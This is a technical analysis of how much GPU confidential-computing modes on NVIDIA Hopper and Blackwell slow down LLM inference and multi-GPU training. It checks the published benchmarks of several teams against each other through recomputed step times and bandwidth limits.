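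Phala found the same problem in vLLM. Overlapped scheduling shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds in normal mode but lengthened it by about 4 in confidential mode. In one profile, 1,138 small-copy calls accounted for 1.54 seconds of a 1.56-second slowdown. Turning off the overlap with one flag recovered 57% of the loss.

The better fix moves the copy to a separate worker thread. The copy then blocks that thread instead of the scheduler, which can keep preparing the next step. NVIDIA's patched SGLang works this way. In Phala's vLLM version, the worker thread recovered up to 92% of the loss with 512 concurrent requests, but the team lost access to the B300 before it could repeat that run.

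Asad and Grunseid report that the patches, together with full CUDA graphs, cut the single-GPU loss from 35–39% to under 1%. But the high figure is for Qwen3-8B and the low one is for Qwen2.5-72B, whose steps are longer, so any given delay would be a smaller share of each step. Even the larger model lost 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

They also report that the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. These times are close to those for Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, which were 8.28 in confidential mode and 5.48 in normal mode. If they are for that model, the patches removed almost all of the slowdown but left about 3%. The patches clearly work, but "under 1%" is probably a little optimistic for small models.

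### Why these results don't carry over to training

A training program has no scheduler waiting for tokens. Each batch comes from the dataset, so the CPU can queue a whole step without seeing any result from the last one. It may read back the loss for a log, but it can do so every hundred steps. Even a 2.8-millisecond stall at every step would add only about 0.1% to the shortest eight-GPU training step that Asad and Grunseid timed, which took more than two seconds.

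Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because it alternates between generating text with the current model and training on that text. Generation is ordinary inference, so the blocked readback would slow it and the worker thread would help.

The repair doesn't help the training phase, because it restores an overlap that training never lost. It doesn't reduce the launches in a forward or backward pass, or the time GPUs spend exchanging data. After Asad and Grunseid applied the patches to their eight-GPU inference server, the remaining slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. They attribute their entire training slowdown to the same traffic.

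Inference also exchanges far less data per step than training. A server generating responses to 32 requests at once handles 32 tokens per step, while a training step on eight sequences of 4,096 tokens handles 32,768. The slowdown is larger while the model reads the prompt, which is the part of inference most like training.

An experiment by Asad and Grunseid shows this. They kept the prompt at 1,024 tokens and the load at 32 requests, and changed only the length of the answer. The times below are calculated from their throughput figures, with each request receiving 1/32 of the total.

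| Answer length | Throughput loss | Time per request, normal mode | Extra time in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% | 4.8 s | 0.8 s |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% | 12.8 s | 1.0 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% | 25.9 s | 0.3 s |

The extra time stays at roughly a second while the answer grows fourfold, so most of it must come from something that happens once per request. Asad and Grunseid identify this as the encrypted all-reduce while the model processes the prompt. The last row's departure from this pattern could be noise, since their runs vary by about two percentage points, or half a second on a 26-second request. Longer answers spread the same delay over more tokens, so NVIDIA's choice of 1,024-token answers helped keep its losses in single digits. A training step has no similar low-overhead phase to offset the delay.

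NVIDIA says it measured the time to the first token, which is mostly spent processing the prompt, but its results table shows only throughput and the time per later token.

The software for exchanging data also differs between inference and training. In SGLang, a custom all-reduce kernel handles most of the exchange by default, and Asad and Grunseid found that it used the same algorithm in both modes. Training frameworks normally rely on NCCL, so they can lose the switch's arithmetic on Blackwell. Inference benchmarks that use SGLang's custom kernel don't include that loss.

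NVIDIA has promoted confidential training since 2023. *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing*, an NVIDIA post about the H100, lists training first among four uses and promises the computing power "to accelerate the time to train", but gives no figure for the training slowdown. The July 2026 post doesn't give one either. It attributes the losses in inference to slower kernel launches and slower copies from the CPU, and doesn't mention traffic between GPUs as a cause.

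## Checking the study that reported slowdowns of 8.7 and 41.6 times

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported the largest published slowdowns for distributed training, including an average of 8.68 times and a slowdown of 41.6 times for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs. Both figures depend on encryption code they wrote themselves, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver for training on several GPUs inside one confidential virtual machine. A rough check with measurements from real Blackwell hardware suggests that encrypting the same GPT-2-XL traffic would lengthen a step by about 10%.

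### What the study ran

Lee and colleagues trained six models with data parallelism on two, four and eight GPUs, including ResNet models for image recognition, BERT models for text analysis and GPT-2 models for text generation. They kept the batch per GPU fixed as they added GPUs, at 1,024 images for ResNet, 128 text sequences for BERT and one sequence for GPT-2.

On eight GPUs, the average slowdown was 16 times, and GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long. The averages are probably geometric means, which are less affected by extreme values than ordinary means. If 8.68 were the ordinary mean for the six models on four GPUs, their slowdowns would add up to 52, but GPT-2-XL (41.64) and GPT-2-Large (42.36) alone add up to 84. The study also reports 41.64 as the maximum on four GPUs, although its figure for GPT-2-Large is higher.

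A batch of one sequence makes the slowdown look as large as possible, because each step then does little computation relative to encryption. The text came from CrowS-Pairs, a set of single sentences for measuring social bias in language models, so each GPU may have processed only a few dozen tokens per step. Lee and colleagues say that GPU memory limited the batch to one. That seems doubtful, because GPT-2-XL's weights, gradients and the two extra values per weight that the common Adam optimiser stores take up about 25 GB, and an H100 has at least 80 GB.

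The BERT models, with their larger batches, slowed down much less. On two GPUs, the forward and backward passes took an average of 40% of each confidential step for the BERT models, while encryption took more than 93% of the step for both GPT-2 models.

### Counting the cryptographic operations

PyTorch collects the gradients of neighbouring layers into a bucket and starts an all-reduce when the bucket is full. A larger model fills more buckets. Lee and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiler to count the all-reduces per step and found 38 for BERT-Large and 142 for GPT-2-XL. GPT-2-XL's gradient is about 6.2 GB, so its average bucket held 44 MB. That exceeds PyTorch's usual limit of 25 MB because some of the model's weight matrices are larger than the limit by themselves.

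Each all-reduce on a ring of n GPUs takes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU, one encryption and one decryption on each of its 2(n − 1) turns. With k all-reduces per step, the total for each GPU is

operations per step = 4k(n − 1)

For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, this is 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704.

The slowdowns and operation counts give a rough time for each operation in the emulation. The last column of the table assumes that a normal step takes 187 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues measured that time for a GPT model on one real H100 in confidential mode, processing a single sentence, which leaves almost nothing to encrypt. The two-GPU slowdown is also an estimate, based on their finding that confidential GPT-2 steps took 2.9 times as long on four GPUs as on two.

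| GPUs | Operations per GPU per step | Size of each chunk | Slowdown of GPT-2-XL | Extra time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 568 | 22 MB | about 14 | 4.4 ms |
| 4 | 1,704 | 11 MB | 41.6 | 4.5 ms |
| 8 | 3,976 | 5.5 MB | 81.8 | 3.8 ms |

The time per operation hardly changed while the chunks shrank by a factor of four. Each GPU sends 1.75 times as much data with eight GPUs as with two, so encryption time would have grown by the same factor if it had depended on the number of bytes. Instead, confidential steps for GPT-2 took 6.6 times as long on eight GPUs as on two, close to the sevenfold increase in operations. The emulated encryption therefore behaved as if every operation had a fixed delay of about 4 milliseconds. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 10 to 15 microseconds for an exchange between real Blackwell GPUs, around 300 times less.

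### Encryption on the GPU's general-purpose cores

Lee and colleagues wrote their encryption, decryption and tag-checking code outside NVIDIA's driver, using the OpenSSL library on the CPU and custom CUDA kernels on the GPU. These kernels run on the same general-purpose cores that train the model. An all-reduce normally overlaps with the backward pass, but here the two compete for those cores, which removes much of the overlap.

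Neither Hopper's Protected PCIe mode nor Blackwell handles NVLink traffic this way. Verma and Drean noted the problem in their review of earlier work, where they described this study as the only one on multi-GPU Hopper and said it used "emulated drivers".

The emulated encryption was also slow. On four GPUs, each GPU encrypts 9.3 GB and decrypts 9.3 GB per step. If that work added 7.6 seconds to a 187-millisecond step, it ran at about 2.4 GB/s. A single CPU core in the server that Asad and Grunseid tested could run the same cipher at 13.9 GB/s.

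Lee and colleagues blame the step-by-step computation of the authentication tag, which they describe as inherently sequential. But multiplying out the formula for the running value removes that dependence. After m blocks,

X_m = C_1·H^m ⊕ C_2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ C_m·H

where C_i is the i-th encrypted block and H is the constant that comes from the key. A processor that has computed the powers of H in advance can work out all the terms at once and then combine them. The emulation got some parallelism in a different way, by splitting each message into many separately tagged pieces, an idea from the same group's *Fastrack* paper. The slow tags therefore come from the implementation, and AES-GCM itself does not require them.

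*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supports this with an independent estimate. It assumes about 75 operations per byte and concludes that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit matrix arithmetic, which cipher code on general-purpose cores can't reach. But even a share of 30% would not make a training step 41 times as long.

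### The validation covered one GPU

Lee and colleagues did compare their emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode before they used it on several GPUs.

| Model | Emulated confidential step | Real confidential step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 607 ms | 601 ms |
| BERT | 422 ms | 415 ms |
| GPT | 183 ms | 187 ms |

The times agree to within about 2%, which is good evidence that the emulation handles traffic between CPU and GPU well. But the comparison used a single GPU, which exchanges no gradients with other GPUs, so it did not test the emulated NVLink encryption that causes nearly all of the slowdown on several GPUs. The GPT row is the weakest of the three tests because a batch of one sentence is only a few hundred bytes of input, so the times would have matched even if the emulation had encrypted at a hundredth of the correct speed.

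Some later readers have taken the multi-GPU figures as measurements of real hardware. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* compares the 41.6 with Phala's 7% for inference, calls both numbers "real" and attributes the difference to the speed at which the CPU can encrypt, roughly 4 GB/s. It calculates that a model with a billion weights would need 750 milliseconds of encryption per step on four GPUs. If a step otherwise takes 100 milliseconds, the slowdown is 8.5, close to the published average of 8.7. The agreement is a coincidence, because in the study the GPUs encrypt the gradients themselves and exchange them over NVLink, so the gradients never pass through the CPU.

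The blog post's calculation fits a different customer fairly well, one who has H100s and does not trust NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that NVLink traffic between H100s is unprotected, so GPUs that need a secure channel have to communicate through the host. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, each GPU would have to move 18.6 GB per step across the encrypted CPU link, counting both directions. This would take 4.7 seconds at 4 GB/s, or 1.9 seconds at the 10 GB/s of a newer server. Adding that time to a 187-millisecond step would make it 11 to 26 times as long.

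### A rough check against Blackwell measurements

The calculation below uses measurements from real hardware to estimate roughly how much time NVLink encryption would add to the same GPT-2-XL step on four GPUs, though it is no substitute for running the model. It uses a delay of 15 microseconds for each exchange, the upper end of what Verma and Drean found, and the all-reduce speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on four B200s, 185 GB/s in normal mode and 156 GB/s in confidential mode.

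Fixed delay: 142 all-reduces × 6 turns × 15 µs ≈ 13 ms

Lower bandwidth: 6.2 GB ÷ 156 GB/s − 6.2 GB ÷ 185 GB/s ≈ 6 ms

Together they add about 19 milliseconds. The slowdown is 1.10 for a step of 187 milliseconds and 1.05 for a step of 400.

Several of the assumptions could be wrong, but none by enough to make the published figure plausible. If the delay occurs once per all-reduce instead of on every turn, the 13 milliseconds fall to 2. If the 185 GB/s is NCCL's "bus bandwidth", the calculation should use each GPU's 9.3 GB of traffic, and the 6 milliseconds become 9.

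The communication library may also split a transfer into more exchanges than the calculation counts. Verma and Drean measured the delay on messages of up to 1 MB, while the chunks here are about 11 MB. In the worst case, with a separate delay for every megabyte, the fixed delay would grow to about 140 milliseconds and the slowdown to 1.8 times. To reach a slowdown of 41.6 times, each step would need about 500,000 such delays, one after another.

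Overlapping the all-reduces with the backward pass would reduce the estimate. Lee and colleagues report that in normal mode the all-reduces took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's backward pass. That seems too low, because sending 6.2 GB over an H100's NVLink connections takes at least 14 milliseconds, or 7% of a 187-millisecond step. With either figure, the backward pass is much longer than the exchange, so most of the extra 19 milliseconds could overlap with it without lengthening the step.

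The estimate leaves out kernel launches, which could matter more than the gradients here. A batch of one sentence produces very short kernels, so the GPU has to wait for slow launches. If the step launches 4,000 kernels and each launch takes 28 microseconds longer, as on a server with eight B200s, the launches add 112 milliseconds. The total slowdown would then be about 1.7 times, still far below 41.6, and a larger batch would reduce it.

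### Changes between versions, and a partial reply

Lee and colleagues posted the paper on 20 January 2025 and revised it on 27 March. A third version came later, since it cites NVIDIA documentation that they consulted in May. The headline slowdown for GPT-2-XL on four GPUs stayed at 41.6 times, but other figures changed. An earlier version covered seven models, including the graph network GraphSAGE, which had the smallest slowdown. The average slowdown in that version was 8 times on four GPUs and 11.7 times on eight, and these figures later rose to 8.68 and 16. Leaving out GraphSAGE would raise the average by itself, so the higher figures don't show that encryption had become slower.

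In the third version, Lee and colleagues also come closest to answering the objection that real systems work differently. By then NVIDIA had released Protected PCIe, which they acknowledge allows training "with minimal performance loss". They defend their study by arguing that Protected PCIe assumes NVLink and the NVSwitches are secure, whereas they trust only the CPU and GPU packages. They add that it requires exactly eight GPUs, and many research groups use fewer because the hardware is expensive.

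The point about trust is fair, because Protected PCIe's low overhead comes with a weaker guarantee. NVIDIA also dropped NVLink encryption on Hopper for performance reasons, which suggests that the encryption was slow there. But a stricter threat model only requires the traffic to be encrypted, and Blackwell meets that requirement with far less delay.

Protected PCIe needs eight GPUs, so it would not help a group of two or four H100s. The emulated slowdown still isn't a good forecast for such a group, because NVIDIA offers no mode that would encrypt its NVLink traffic the way the study assumed. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode accepts groups of fewer than eight GPUs.

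### Gradient buckets

Lee and colleagues' advice to increase PyTorch's bucket size, which is set by bucket_cap_mb, holds up better than their slowdown figures. A larger bucket puts more of the gradient into each all-reduce, so the GPUs carry out fewer cryptographic operations. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave this advice but expected many of their findings to hold anyway, because computing a tag takes longer for a larger bucket. When they tested it for the third version, the best bucket size reduced the slowdown to 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four.

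The large gain from sending the same data in fewer pieces is further evidence that the emulation's delay was mostly a fixed time per operation. Real hardware has a much smaller fixed delay, so it has less to gain from larger buckets. Larger buckets also delay communication, because an all-reduce can start only when the GPU has computed every gradient in its bucket. The last bucket has to wait until the backward pass ends, when no computation is left to overlap with its exchange.

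The table below applies the Blackwell figures from the rough check to GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, assuming that the exchanges otherwise keep pace with the backward pass. It counts the fixed delay on every turn with no overlap, which favours larger buckets.

| Bucket size | All-reduces per step | Fixed delay | Last bucket's exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (average in the study) | 142 | 13 ms | 0.3 ms | 13 ms |
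| 500 MB | 13 | 1.2 ms | 3 ms | 4 ms |
| 6.2 GB (the whole gradient) | 1 | 0.1 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |

A moderate increase in bucket size saves about 9 milliseconds, or 5% of a 187-millisecond step, but a single bucket for the whole gradient is slower than the default. If the delay occurs only once per all-reduce, the default adds about 2 milliseconds and is slightly faster than 500 MB buckets. Increasing the bucket size is therefore worth trying on Blackwell, but it will probably change step time by a few percent and could make steps slower.

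Lee and colleagues also advise using a ring for all-reduce instead of a tree. In a tree, the GPUs in the middle decrypt and re-encrypt data for several neighbours. They estimate that a tree takes 1.5 times the cryptographic work of a ring, or 3 times if the two directions of the tree overlap. These estimates come from counting operations, so they don't depend on how fast the emulation ran. The difference matters less on Blackwell, where each operation adds little time.

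Fully sharded data parallelism added only 21% overhead in the same study, although it moves more data than plain data parallelism. If the emulated delay had depended mainly on the number of bytes, sharding should have had the larger overhead. Its overhead was probably lower because sharding groups its traffic into fewer, larger exchanges, although differences in model or batch size could also contribute. The 21% also comes from emulated encryption, so it does not predict the overhead on Blackwell, where the fixed delay is small and the number of bytes matters more.

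## Comparing training runs measured on real hardware

Two teams have published slowdowns for training on eight GPUs in real confidential mode, both in June 2026. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public language models, which means they trained already trained models further on new examples. Asad and Grunseid trained two models owned by their company. The table gives their seven results in the same two measures.

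| Training run | Team | GPUs | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | 1.22 | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | 1.48 | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | 1.27 | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | 1.42 | 29.7% |
| Dense 41B model, bf16 | Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 1.13 | 11.7% |
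| Dense 41B model, FP8 | Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| Mixture-of-experts 43B model | Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 1.11 | 10.0% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. The two teams' results overlap only because of the FP8 run. In all other runs, Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses of less than 12%, while Verma and Drean measured losses of at least 18%.

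### What the two teams ran

Verma and Drean used NeMo AutoModel, which NVIDIA built on Hugging Face's transformers library. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron-core, NVIDIA's library for training large models across many GPUs, together with TransformerEngine. TransformerEngine replaces standard layers with faster versions that merge several operations into one kernel. This reduces the number of kernel launches, so slow launches should affect a Megatron-core run less than an AutoModel run of the same model. Neither team published a launch count for its training runs.

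The AutoModel runs followed NVIDIA's recipes, settings files that fix the model, dataset and batch size. The Llama recipes use SQuAD, a set of short Wikipedia passages with questions. NVIDIA lists the Gemma LoRA recipe as training on MedPix, a set of medical images with questions. The images probably add little to the slowdown. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, at four bytes per colour value, is 12 megabytes and crosses the encrypted CPU link in 3 milliseconds even at 4 GB/s.

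Verma and Drean don't say how the recipes divided the work among the GPUs. The Gemma runs probably used fully sharded data parallelism, since NVIDIA keeps its tensor-parallel recipes for Gemma 4 31B in separate files. NVIDIA's guide to training the same model on scanned receipts, *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 31B on CORD-v2 Receipts*, also uses that method. The Llama runs may have used it too. Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs for the dense model and expert parallelism for the other model.

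Both teams used driver 595.71.05 and Intel TDX, so neither the driver version nor the type of confidential virtual machine explains the gap. Both also turned the CPU and GPU protections on and off together, so their results don't isolate the slowdown caused by the CPU's memory encryption.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to fine-tune a model. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then computes

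output = W·x + B·(A·x)

where x is the layer's input. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the narrow side of A and B is 16. A and B then have 131,072 weights between them, and W has 128 times as many. The program computes gradients and optimiser updates only for A and B.

LoRA slowed down more than full fine-tuning on both models. Verma and Drean attribute this to the overhead that confidential mode adds to each step outside the arithmetic, in launching kernels, copying data and coordinating the GPUs. LoRA needs much of the same orchestration but does less arithmetic, so the overhead takes up a larger share of the step.

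Their explanation can be roughly checked. If confidential mode adds the same number of milliseconds to a full step and a LoRA step, the percentage slowdowns give the ratio of the two step times in normal mode. For Llama, the full run took 27% longer and the LoRA run 42% longer, so the LoRA step would have to be 63% as long as the full step. For Gemma, the slowdowns were 22% and 48%, so the LoRA step would have to be 46% as long.

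Counting arithmetic operations gives a baseline for these measurements. Full fine-tuning does one unit of work in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to compute the weights' gradients. LoRA skips nearly all the work on weight gradients, so it does about two units instead of three, or 67% of the work of full fine-tuning. If the program repeats the forward pass to save memory, as the one in NVIDIA's Gemma guide does, LoRA needs about three units and full fine-tuning needs four, so the ratio is 75%.

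The Llama result is close to the predicted range. The Gemma result is well outside it, so a fixed overhead probably doesn't fully explain it. The Gemma LoRA recipe may have used a smaller batch, or confidential mode may have added more time to the LoRA steps, since LoRA's A and B matrices need extra kernels. Step times would settle the question, but Verma and Drean published only the relative losses.

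The results are also evidence against gradient encryption being the main cause of the slowdown. LoRA exchanges gradients only for its small matrices A and B, about a hundredth of the usual amount, yet it lost more throughput than full fine-tuning. The comparison is less clear under fully sharded data parallelism, because the GPUs still have to gather slices of the unchanged weights twice per step. But LoRA removes one of the three large exchanges and about a third of the arithmetic, so slower links should affect the two methods about equally.

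### FP8 and the "10 to 13%" headline

Most large training runs do their arithmetic in 16-bit formats such as bf16. FP8 training uses 8-bit numbers for matrix multiplications, which can make them up to twice as fast on NVIDIA's GPUs. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so the program scales each tensor before converting it. The "delayed" variant that Asad and Grunseid used sets the scale from the largest values in earlier steps. GPUs still exchange data in the larger format.

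| Run | Step in normal mode | Step in confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.85 s |
| Dense, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 0.24 s |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the slowdown from confidential training on eight GPUs as "10 to 13%". One of their summary tables limits this range to bf16, but their closing table omits that condition, even though the slowdown for FP8 was 24%. The range also seems to mix throughput loss with added training time, because the mixture-of-experts run lost 10% of its throughput but took 11% longer.

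They say FP8 slows down more because it shortens the step, so the same data exchanges take up a larger share of it. But in normal mode, the FP8 step was 4% longer than the bf16 step. If both runs exchanged the same data, slower exchanges should have added about the same 1.85 seconds to each. The FP8 run slowed by 3.5 seconds, so the other 1.65 seconds must have another source.

Format conversion and delayed scaling both seem unlikely to account for the 1.65 seconds. Converting between formats adds kernel launches, but at 28 microseconds each, it would take 59,000 extra launches per step. Delayed scaling makes the GPUs share their largest values in small exchanges, but at 12.5 microseconds each, it would take more than 100,000 of them. The paper has no repeated training runs, so the FP8 run in confidential mode may also have been unusually slow.

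Asad and Grunseid recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs. That is sound advice for their setup, where FP8 was slower even in normal mode, but not for every setup. Confidential mode slowed FP8 training by a factor of 1.24 and bf16 training by 1.13, a ratio of about 1.10. If that ratio held elsewhere, FP8 would still be faster than bf16 in confidential mode wherever it was more than 10% faster in normal mode.

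### Whether encrypted exchanges explain the loss

The teams disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid write that it is "entirely encrypted collective communication" and class it as a hardware limit that software can't reduce. Verma and Drean attribute it to overhead around each step, much of which larger batches and fewer launches would reduce. Which explanation is right matters to a customer deciding whether to spend engineering time on a slow training run.

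The evidence for "entirely" is indirect. Asad and Grunseid found that matrix multiplication and GPU memory were no slower, and that the GPUs were equally busy in both modes. These results rule out slower arithmetic but not slower launches. They don't publish a breakdown of a training step that would show how long the exchanges took.

If the links keep a fraction b of their bandwidth, the lost bandwidth can make a step take at most 1/b times as long, so it cannot fully explain a larger slowdown. Asad and Grunseid state the same limit in their discussion of inference. The table applies this limit using each team's own bandwidth measurements.

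| Runs | Bandwidth kept | Largest slowdown from lower bandwidth | Measured slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on H200s | 94% | 1.06 | 1.22 and 1.48 |
| Llama on B300s | 89% | 1.12 | 1.27 and 1.42 |
| Dense model on B200s | 84% | 1.19 | 1.13 and 1.24 |
| Mixture of experts on B200s | 87% | 1.15 | 1.11 |

Five of the seven runs exceed the limit. The H200 runs are the clearest evidence, because they lost 18% and 32% of throughput with NVLink unencrypted. The FP8 run exceeds even the 1.22× slowdown limit implied by the worst NVLink test result, an 18% drop in write speed.

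The remaining two runs are within the limit only if exchanges filled at least 70% of each step, and they could not have filled that much. The dense bf16 run averaged 627 trillion operations per second on each GPU, about 40% of the 1,574 trillion that Phala measured for pure matrix multiplication on a B300. At the speed Phala measured, arithmetic would take 40% of the step, which leaves at most 60% for exchanges and limits the slowdown to 1.11. The same calculation for the mixture-of-experts run gives a limit of 1.09. Both measured slowdowns are about two percentage points above these limits. The difference could be noise, but real steps also spend time on other work, so the true limits are lower.

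### What else could have slowed each run

For the dense model, the most likely additional cause is that the switches could no longer sum the gradients and activations. Asad and Grunseid don't describe the model's layers, but the published speed allows a rough estimate of how much data had to be summed. Eight GPUs, each running at 627 trillion operations per second for 13.95 seconds, can process about 280,000 tokens through 41 billion weights. If the model has 50 layers and a width of 8,192, tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces of about 4.7 GB each per layer, or about 930 GB per step.

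If the switches do the summing in normal mode, each GPU sends the 930 GB once, which takes 1.2 seconds at 764 GB/s. In confidential mode, eight GPUs in a ring each send 1.75 times as much data at 84% of the speed, which takes 2.5 seconds. The extra 1.3 seconds would be about 70% of the measured 1.85-second increase. If the GPUs used a ring in both modes, the lower bandwidth would add only 0.4 seconds.

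Lower bandwidth could add about 1.6 seconds if the exchanges ran at only 185 GB/s in normal mode, as in the NCCL test. But they would then take 63% of the normal step, slightly more than the arithmetic leaves time for. So Asad and Grunseid are probably right that communication caused most of the slowdown in this run, and that software can't easily recover the lost time. Most of the added time, though, probably went on sending more data through the GPUs, and a smaller part on encrypting each byte.

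Their mixture-of-experts run fits that explanation less well, because its all-to-all exchanges couldn't use the switches' arithmetic in normal mode either. Its step took 0.24 seconds longer, equal to about 8,600 launches at 28 microseconds each. A typical step has hundreds to thousands of launches, and routing tokens to experts adds many small kernels, so slow launches could explain much of this slowdown if few of them overlapped with computation.

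Losing the switches probably matters less for the Llama runs on B300s. Under fully sharded data parallelism, a GPU must receive every slice it lacks, whichever route the slices take, and summing in the switch doesn't reduce the bytes needed to combine gradients. The fixed delay is also small, because three exchanges for each of the model's 80 layers, at 15 microseconds each, add less than 4 milliseconds.

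Launches are more likely to explain the slowdown. Ten thousand launches at 28 microseconds each would add 0.28 seconds to a step. If the step took about one second, that would account for the 27% slowdown in full fine-tuning. A step of that length is plausible with short SQuAD passages and small batches.

The H200 runs are harder to explain this way. According to NVIDIA's receipt guide, 500 fine-tuning steps of Gemma 4 31B take about 45 minutes on eight H100s, or 5.4 seconds per step. That time includes saving a checkpoint and running a validation test every 100 steps, as NVIDIA's settings for the receipt task specify. A 22% slowdown would add 1.2 seconds to a 5.4-second step, which would require 100,000 launches at 12 microseconds each. If the step took half a second, the same slowdown would require about 9,000.

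Verma and Drean may therefore be right about the cause, but only if their training steps were short. If the steps lasted several seconds, something else in the CPU and GPU protections must have slowed training, and neither team's microbenchmarks point to a likely cause.

### Which differences the data isolate

The published runs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between the teams' results to either the frameworks or the GPUs.

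| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | Model, GPUs, framework | Training method, possibly batch size |
| FP8 and bf16 | Model, GPUs, framework, tensor parallelism | Number format |
| Gemma and Llama | Framework | Model, dataset, GPU generation |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts models | GPUs, framework | Model, way of dividing the work, step length |
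| The two teams | Driver, Intel TDX | Models, frameworks, GPUs, probably the way of dividing the work |

Only the LoRA and FP8 comparisons come close to isolating one factor. Verma and Drean conclude that Hopper has lower overhead than Blackwell, which agrees with their launch and inference tests, but their training results are mixed. The H200s lost less than the B300s in full fine-tuning (18.0% against 21.0%) but more with LoRA (32.3% against 29.7%), and the two GPUs were training different models.

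Step length alone doesn't predict the slowdown either. Of the runs Asad and Grunseid timed, the mixture-of-experts run had by far the shortest step and the smallest slowdown. If confidential mode had added the same 0.24 seconds to the dense model's step, that run would have slowed by less than 2%. Instead, the extra time grew with the amount of work, which is consistent with exchanges causing it. In the LoRA comparison, the relative overhead grew as the work shrank, as it would if the delay were fixed. Both explanations can be correct for the runs they came from.

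Verma and Drean ran each training job once per mode and took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. A median corrects for a few odd steps but not for a run that is slow throughout. Noise of about two percentage points, as in the inference runs by Asad and Grunseid, could account for the three-point gap between Gemma and Llama in full fine-tuning, but not for the gaps of 14 and 9 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

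### How much the training code matters

The framework can change training speed far more than confidential mode does. Verma and Drean mention working with the company Workshop Labs to measure the overhead of post-training (training that follows a model's initial training) on multi-GPU Hopper systems. They used Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large mixture-of-experts model, but give no figure for the overhead.

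One of the company's developers, addiefoote8, wrote on Hacker News that Hugging Face's software would have been messy to use for this model, Kimi. The team put Kimi into another framework, PrimeRL, and checked its outputs against those of the service run by Moonshot, which developed the model. PrimeRL's fully sharded data parallelism suited Kimi badly because memory was the bottleneck, so the team added expert parallelism. With further optimisations, they reported raising the speed on one server with eight H200s from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second, a factor of 53.

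Those two speeds show how much the baseline can vary, though they don't compare confidential mode with normal mode. A slowdown factor depends on its baseline. Suppose confidential mode adds 0.28 seconds to every step. An efficient program that takes one second per step then slows by a factor of 1.28. An inefficient program that takes ten seconds for the same work slows by a factor of only 1.03, although it is still much slower in both modes. A low slowdown factor can therefore come from a slow program, so tokens per second in confidential mode is a better measure for a customer choosing between frameworks.

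Optimisation can also lower the slowdown if it removes launches or copies faster than it removes computation. This may partly explain why the Megatron-core runs did better than the AutoModel runs. Testing this would require training the same model with both frameworks on the same server.

### Fine-tuning with weights in CPU memory

In late 2026, the four AutoModel runs and the three Megatron-core runs were still the main public evidence on eight-GPU training. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, had listed no newer training benchmark on its blog by 19 November.

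An earlier measurement on real hardware found a larger loss than any of them. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on one H100 lost up to 36.2% of its throughput in confidential mode, a 1.57× slowdown. The loss came from the link between the CPU and the GPU, because the program kept the model's weights in the CPU's memory and copied them to the GPU as needed. Programs do this when a model and its working data don't fit on the GPU.

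The models, OPT-13B and OPT-30B, were trained on one pass through about 6,000 conversations. Text generation with the same setup lost 82.8% to 88.2% of its throughput, making it about 6 to 8 times slower. Generation does much less arithmetic than training for each byte of weights copied, so it has less computation to run during the transfers.

*PipeLLM* reduces the slowdown by encrypting weights before the GPU needs them. Programs usually load weights in the same order each time, so the software can predict which ones come next and encrypt them on several CPU threads. The encrypted copy would be out of date if the program then changed the data, so the software write-protects those memory pages and discards the copy if the program tries to write to them.

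The prediction might also use the wrong AES-GCM message number. If the number is too high, the software sends one-byte dummy messages until the count catches up. If the number is too low, the software has to encrypt the data again.

With these changes, the performance loss fell below 19.6% in both the fine-tuning and the generation tests. Most of the remaining loss came from copies to the GPU, which peaked at 40 GB/s, compared with about 56 GB/s in normal mode. A user can avoid the problem by keeping the weights on the GPU. OPT-13B's weights use about 26 GB, a third of the H100's memory, so whether they need to be in CPU memory depends on the batch size and on how much other data the training program stores on the GPU.

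## Extending an estimate to several servers

A slowdown measured on one eight-GPU server does not apply to a run on thousands of GPUs. Within a server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, which keeps 84% to 89% of its normal speed in Blackwell's confidential mode. Traffic to other servers goes through a network card, and confidential mode blocks the fast route to that card. The slower route probably provides only 6% to 20% of the normal speed.

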